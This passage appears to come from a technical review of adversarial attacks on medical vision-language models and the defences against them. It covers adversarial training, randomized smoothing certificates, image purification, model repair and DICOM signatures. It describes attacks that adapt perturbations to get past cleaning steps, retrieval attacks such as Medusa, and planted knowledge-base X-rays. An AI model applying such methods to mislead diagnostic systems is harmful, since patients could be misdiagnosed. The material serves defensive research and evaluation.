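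| BiomedCLIP | 64.0 | 61.0 | 33.0 | 60.5 | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| UniMed-CLIP | 58.5 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| BMC-CLIP | 50.5 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 32.5 | 38.0 |

Rad-CLIP provides the most convincing evidence. It read most films correctly before the attack and then got two thirds of them wrong, even under the stricter limit. Two of the other models were hardly better than guessing before the attack, which would score 50% on this set. Changes to the display did the most damage to all four models, though for BMC-CLIP they did only slightly more than changes to delivery.

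Limiting the attacker to realistic processing removes nearly all the freedom of a pixel attack, but it also leaves so few settings to search that the attacker doesn't need gradients. The attacker can adjust seven settings in the display stage, two in the delivery stage, and the strength and shape of the shading, whereas a pixel attack can change any of the 50,176 pixels in a small X-ray. At an SSIM of 0.9, even trying many random settings and keeping the most damaging cut Rad-CLIP's accuracy to 37.0%, close to the 33.5% from a more systematic search.

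Chen and colleagues conclude that chained stages do more damage than any single stage, but their comparison nearly guarantees this result. The figures for the chain match those for the most damaging of seven combinations, chosen separately for each film. Three of the seven are the single stages themselves, so the chain can hardly appear less damaging than any one of them. The size of the gap is more informative. For BiomedCLIP, display changes alone account for 31 of the 39.5 points lost.

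The same selection makes the numbers a poor guide to everyday errors. For each film, the search used the correct answer to pick the version that misled the model most. If a model was unsure about a film, one misleading version out of many would count as a failure, even if the model read nearly all the others correctly. To learn how often its export settings cause mistakes, a hospital would have to apply them to its own films and count every result.

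An SSIM of 0.8 also does not guarantee that the altered image would be read the same way as the original. A narrower window can turn the faint lung markings beyond a pneumothorax black, or merge a pale nodule with the rib beside it, and stronger compression can smear a thin line. As shown earlier, losing a small finding barely changes SSIM. Chen and colleagues set their limits by SSIM rather than by having radiologists reread the films, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of images that no longer showed the disease. A radiologist with the original 12-bit film could widen the window again and recover the finding, but the model receives only the altered version.

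## Defences and what they cover

A defence against changes of four grey levels may not protect against an adjusted brightness curve. A defence may also stop working once the attacker knows about it. Its success rate therefore means little unless we know which changes it was tested on and what the attacker knew.

### Training on attacked films

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and teach it the right answers to the altered films. Write θ for the model's weights, y for the right answer and L for the loss of that answer. Developers look for the θ that minimises the average, over all training films, of

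max L(x + δ, y; θ), over every δ within the budget ε

For each batch of films, adversarial training runs a few steps of PGD to find a perturbation δ that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered films. It has to repeat the attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

If the budget is small, the maximum is roughly

L(x, y; θ) + ε · Σ|gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss at pixel i. The second term adds up many small aligned pushes, the same effect that moved the score by 0.79 in the earlier linear example. Training that shrinks this term leaves an attacker with less to exploit, but it can also make the model less sensitive to faint signs of disease.

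Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, measured how adversarial training affects classifiers' accuracy. With small collections of knee MRI and lung CT, adversarially trained models were clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. With 191,027 chest X-rays the gap was smaller, and it closed when the researchers trained separate batch-normalisation layers for ordinary and altered films. These layers rescale the network's internal values to a standard average and spread, and each kind of film needed its own set because the values differ between them. On 22,433 films from another collection, the resulting model was still slightly worse than an ordinary one at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis.

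Separate layers are awkward in practice, because each film has to go through one set and nobody knows in advance which ones an attacker has altered. The layers for ordinary films preserve accuracy by keeping the network more sensitive to its input, which may also make the network easier to attack when it uses them.

Six radiologists also rated maps of the pixels that most affected each model's loss, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clearly pointing to the disease). For X-rays, the maps averaged 0.57 for the ordinary model and 2.69 for the hardened model with separate layers. The maps show the same gradients that an attacker follows. If a hardened model's gradients are concentrated on the edge of the heart or on an opacity, an attack has to change the parts of the film that a radiologist examines, so it is harder to leave the correct reading unchanged.

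### SafeMed-R1 and its 59 points

*SafeMed-R1* applied adversarial training to Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose answering model. Its researchers fine-tuned one version to answer medical questions directly. A second version, which reasons before it answers, also went through reinforcement learning, in which a separate model scored its reasoning and training made high-scoring responses more likely. For the hardened versions, they ran PGD during every stage of training. The accuracies were:

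| Model | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, as published | 68.75% | 54.38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, as published | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Fine-tuned, answers directly | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Fine-tuned, reasons first | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Hardened, answers directly | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Hardened, reasons first | 91.47% | 84.45% |

These figures give equal weight to eight types of medical image. The paper does not separate chest X-rays from other X-rays. On X-rays as a whole, the attack lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 75% to 60%, that of the published Qwen model from 89% to 54%, and that of the fine-tuned direct version from 92.2% to 23.5%. The hardened direct version scored 92.8% on unaltered X-rays, so hardening did not reduce accuracy there, but it reduced average accuracy on unaltered images of all types by just under 3 points.

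The paper reports a gain of 59 points under attack, from about 25% for the fine-tuned model to 84.45%. The published model scored 59.5% under attack, so the gain over that model is about 25 points. Most of the protection seems to come from ordinary adversarial training, since the hardened direct version scored 82.27% without reinforcement learning.

The published MedGemma lost only about a fifth of its accuracy, which is odd because Shiroshima and Takemoto misled MedGemma in over 80% of their cases when they attacked it with its own gradients. The attack in *SafeMed-R1* may have been weak, and the paper doesn't give the budget or number of steps used in testing. The attack may also have suited the fine-tuned models better. They answer in a fixed format, so a loss computed on the expected text follows their answers closely, whereas MedGemma may word its answers differently. MedGemma may also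 rely more on the wording of the question, as it did in the experiments by Lotfinia and colleagues. The scores for both published models are whole percentages for every image type, which suggests samples of about 100 questions each. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Another sign that the attack could have been stronger is that the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell only to about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. An attack that reliably steers a model towards wrong answers should push accuracy well below that. The 84.45% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the hardened model's accuracy against a thorough attacker.

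The attack used in training could change each value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It took five steps of 0.002, so a value could reach that limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. The paper's method section describes changes to the image, but its settings describe changes to "input embeddings". If the attack changed the vectors that the language model receives, the 0.01 has no fixed equivalent in grey levels, and the training may have done little to protect the image encoder.

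The researchers tested only PGD attacks on the image and acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly test other optimisation methods, attacks on the text, or attacks designed to exploit the model's reasoning. Hardening an answering model also doesn't protect a retriever with its own image encoder, which would need separate training.

RAN (2024), an earlier method, addresses a different problem, altered training images, although it is often grouped with these defences. Han, Jin and colleagues trained CLIP models on radiology images after an attacker had altered up to 30% of them, then tried to correct the damage during fine-tuning. They added a small network and trained it to keep its features uncorrelated, close to the original ones and well separated by disease. With 20% of the training images altered, this raised accuracy on ordinary chest X-rays from 80.2% to 81.8%. With none altered, accuracy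 rose nearly as much, from 81.2% to 82.5%, so most of the benefit was probably unrelated to the attack.

### A guarantee of half a grey level

Adversarial training does not prove that a better attack will fail. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) argues for provably robust defences, since many earlier ones looked secure only because their gradients were obscured.

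Randomised smoothing provides such a proof. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the model for an answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If p is the probability of that answer under noise, and p is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Length here is straight-line length, as in the earlier inequality for embeddings. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 3.09 for p = 0.999.

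The proof relies on overlap. The noisy copies of the original film and of the altered film form two clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖δ‖ apart. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that the model has to give mostly the same answers in both. In the worst case, the probability of the winning answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker found δ, so it holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

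For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.999, R is about 0.77. A 224 × 224 image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 12.2. The guarantee covers a uniform change of only about half a grey level. If the software adds the noise to a single grey channel before copying it to all three, the same R covers about 0.9 levels, because there are fewer values to change. In that single-channel case, it also covers a change of nearly 20 levels confined to a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, so the guarantee is less weak against small local edits.

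Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes in the image, but it also hides the disease. At σ = 0.25, the noise already has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, about three times the example nodule's 20-level contrast with its surroundings. To cover a uniform change of 8/255 with p still at 0.999, σ would have to be about 3.9, nearly four times the full range from black to white.

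### Certified results on chest X-rays

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports certified results for medical matching models, including MedCLIP on chest X-rays. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing usually needs a model trained on noisy images, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. Hussein and colleagues avoided retraining MedCLIP by adjusting the text prompts that describe each diagnosis to work better on noisy X-rays.

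In one version they learned the prompts from 16 labelled examples per class and then left them fixed. In another they also adapted the prompts to each test film, using 100 noisy copies. Certified accuracy is the share of films that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated R:

| R | Uniform change covered, in grey levels | COVID, fixed prompts | COVID, adapted prompts | Pneumonia, fixed prompts | Pneumonia, adapted prompts |
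|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 58.0% | 69.0% | 34.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 48.8% | 68.4% | 31.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 47.6% | 52.8% | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 42.8% | 52.6% | 23.6% | 32.0% |

If the classes are equally common, guessing would score about 50% on the two-class COVID task and 33% on the three-class pneumonia task. At R = 0.75 the better version certifies 52.6% of the COVID films, but it gets only 53.0% of them right without an attack. A model that always gave the same answer, as LLaVA-Med did, would produce much the same result, and even its wrong answers would carry a guarantee.

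The adapted prompts also weaken the proof, which assumes that the same classifier processes the original and the altered film. If the software adapts its prompts to each film, altering a film may change the prompts and therefore the classifier. The fixed prompts don't have this problem, but their results are lower throughout.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) cites early work that used up to 100,000 noisy copies per photograph and over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 photographs. If a model took one second per short answer, 10,000 copies of one X-ray would take nearly three hours. Using fewer copies weakens the guarantee because p becomes less certain. With σ = 0.25, 99.9% confidence and a model that gives the same answer every time, R is 0.95 for 100,000 copies, 0.80 for 10,000 and 0.62 for 1,000.

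Free text creates a further difficulty, because two reports with the same meaning rarely have the same words. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, have a second language model group the answers by meaning before the vote. They correct for its mistakes with

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

where q is the share of answers that the judge places in the winning group and e is the judge's error rate. If e is below one half, leaving out the correction gives a lower and therefore safe value of p.

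This formula assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that the judge mistakes each for the other equally often. Suppose 85% of a model's answers report a pneumothorax, and the judge classifies all of these correctly but also counts a tenth of the denials as reports. The vote is then 86.5%, and the certificate slightly overstates the model's robustness. A judge that tends to miss the word "no" would cause this kind of error.

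A certificate for a report covers only the differences that the judge uses to group reports. If the judge groups reports by whether they mention a pneumothorax, an attacker could still change the findings about a fracture. Seferis and colleagues tested their method on general-purpose models against attacks meant to produce harmful text. *SafeMed-R1* describes smoothing for medical answers but reports no certified results.

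Changes to brightness or contrast, such as the earlier shift of 19 grey levels, usually fall far outside these guarantees. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead certifies models against changes of shape, size and style, using text descriptions to represent each change. This approach reflects clinical plausibility better than pixel distance does, but the work isn't medical, and such a certificate would be only as reliable as the model's interpretation of phrases such as "slightly overexposed".

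### Cleaning the image first

A hospital can also try to remove a perturbation by compressing the X-ray, smoothing it or rebuilding it with a diffusion model before passing it to the vision-language model. Many perturbations are fine patterns that depend on exact pixel values, while signs of disease tend to cover larger areas, so mild processing can disrupt the attack more than it obscures the disease.

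Smoothing also weakens some findings, because they are as fine as the perturbation. If the software replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, a pattern that brightens and darkens pixels at random weakens by a factor of three. A white line one pixel wide, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, loses contrast by the same factor.

In diffusion purification, a generator removes the added noise by filling in what usually appears in its training images, which may not include an unusual finding. Hussein and colleagues tested a related method, using a ready-made diffusion model to remove the noise added for smoothing. With this method, MedCLIP correctly classified only 44% to 56% of unattacked films on the two-class COVID task. A generator trained on radiographs might do better, but a hospital would need to check accuracy on ordinary films before using it as a defence.

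Tests of cleaning methods often overstate how well they work, because the attacker computed the perturbation for the model alone. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can treat it as part of the model and search for a perturbation that still works after cleaning. If the step includes rounding, as JPEG compression does, the attacker must first replace the rounding with a smooth approximation to get usable gradients. Seferis and colleagues note that attackers have broken most defences that lack a proof of robustness.

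Even without such adjustments, cleaning may not be enough. Medusa still succeeded on 43% of images after diffusion purification. M3Att's planted X-rays also passed most filters on the knowledge base.

### Repairing a model after an attack

Chen and colleagues tried to repair matching models that had failed under CoDA, their attack made from ordinary image processing. They left the image encoder's weights alone and added one small trainable matrix, W. If T holds the vectors that the encoder produces for the patches of an image, the repaired model uses

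T + TWᵀ

W was trained on clean images to classify correctly, give similar scores to two mildly processed copies of the same image, and reproduce the pattern of similarities between patches found by a second model, the teacher. This repair recovered part of the lost accuracy, and more with the teacher than without it. The repaired models were still clearly less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, especially for X-ray and CT.

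The test also favours the repair. Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models on stored images from the original attack, without running a new attack on them. CoDA had chosen those images because they misled the original model, so almost any change to the model might have helped with some of them. A new attack on the repaired models would show how much of the improvement remains against new images.

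UniMed-CLIP is also a questionable choice of teacher for X-rays. It was chosen because it scored higher under attack than Rad-CLIP, the model to be repaired, but both scored worse than random guessing under attack. UniMed-CLIP was also far less accurate on clean X-rays, so it may have had less accuracy to lose.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether answering models could flag images that a hospital's equipment and software could not plausibly have produced. The GPT and Gemini models did fairly well on clean images and much worse on attacked ones, often with high confidence. The medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0% on the attacked images, the same score a model would get by accepting every image. But CoDA uses only routine operations, so "plausible" is a defensible answer. A narrower question, such as whether the image matches the archived one, would probably work better.

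### Protecting the files

A digital signature can show whether an X-ray's pixels have changed since the scanner's software signed it. The software computes a short code from the pixel values and encrypts it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check whether the pixels still produce the same code, and changing one pixel by one level makes the check fail. Signatures work equally well against perturbations, CT-GAN edits and altered brightness curves, regardless of the model.

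DICOM, the standard format for medical images, defines digital signatures in Part 15, but hospitals can use the format without them. A signature protects an image only between signing and checking. A device hidden on the hospital network, like the one Mirsky and colleagues used, cannot alter an image unnoticed if the scanner signs it, but it can if the image store signs the image on arrival.

Converting the original to a smaller 8-bit image also breaks its signature, so the hospital has to check the signature first and then convert the image with software that an attacker can't reach. Otherwise, a malicious browser extension could change the copy after the check.

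Digital signatures do little against the frauds that Finlayson and colleagues describe, in which the clinic itself alters the X-ray. The clinic may control the machine that holds the signing key, so it could sign the X-ray after altering it. X-rays that patients upload often carry no signature, and a service that rejected them would lose much of its purpose.

For a knowledge base, the corresponding measure is to control who can add entries and record each change. Yang and colleagues found that their planted images did little harm once the original reports were restored. A hospital could therefore remove much of the risk by retrieving only an identifier from the knowledge base and fetching the report from the official patient record. This would not stop Medusa, which makes the system retrieve genuine reports from the wrong patients.

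### Second opinions

A hospital can compare the answers of two models and send disagreements to a radiologist. This helps most if the models use different image encoders. MedGemma and MedSigLIP, for example, use the same one. An attacker who knows which models the hospital uses can still optimize the image against both, as Medusa does with its surrogate models.

Comparing two models' answers also raises many false alarms. If each model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions about unaltered films correctly and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of those questions. Models that make the same mistakes disagree less often, but they are less useful as checks on each other.

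A radiologist provides a more independent check by reading the film before seeing the model's output. A reader who sees "no pneumothorax" first may look less carefully for one. Reading the film first takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save, and it can't help when an insurer or an automatic triage system acts on the output directly. It also fails against edits like CT-GAN's, which deceive radiologists too.

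Regulators name these attacks but don't specify how to test for them. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical software that uses AI lists data poisoning and model evasion, which includes altered inputs, among the threats for manufacturers to address. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples "where appropriate" once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Neither text sets a perturbation budget, an attack method or a minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer could nominally address the threat by reporting a test against a weak attack of a few steps.
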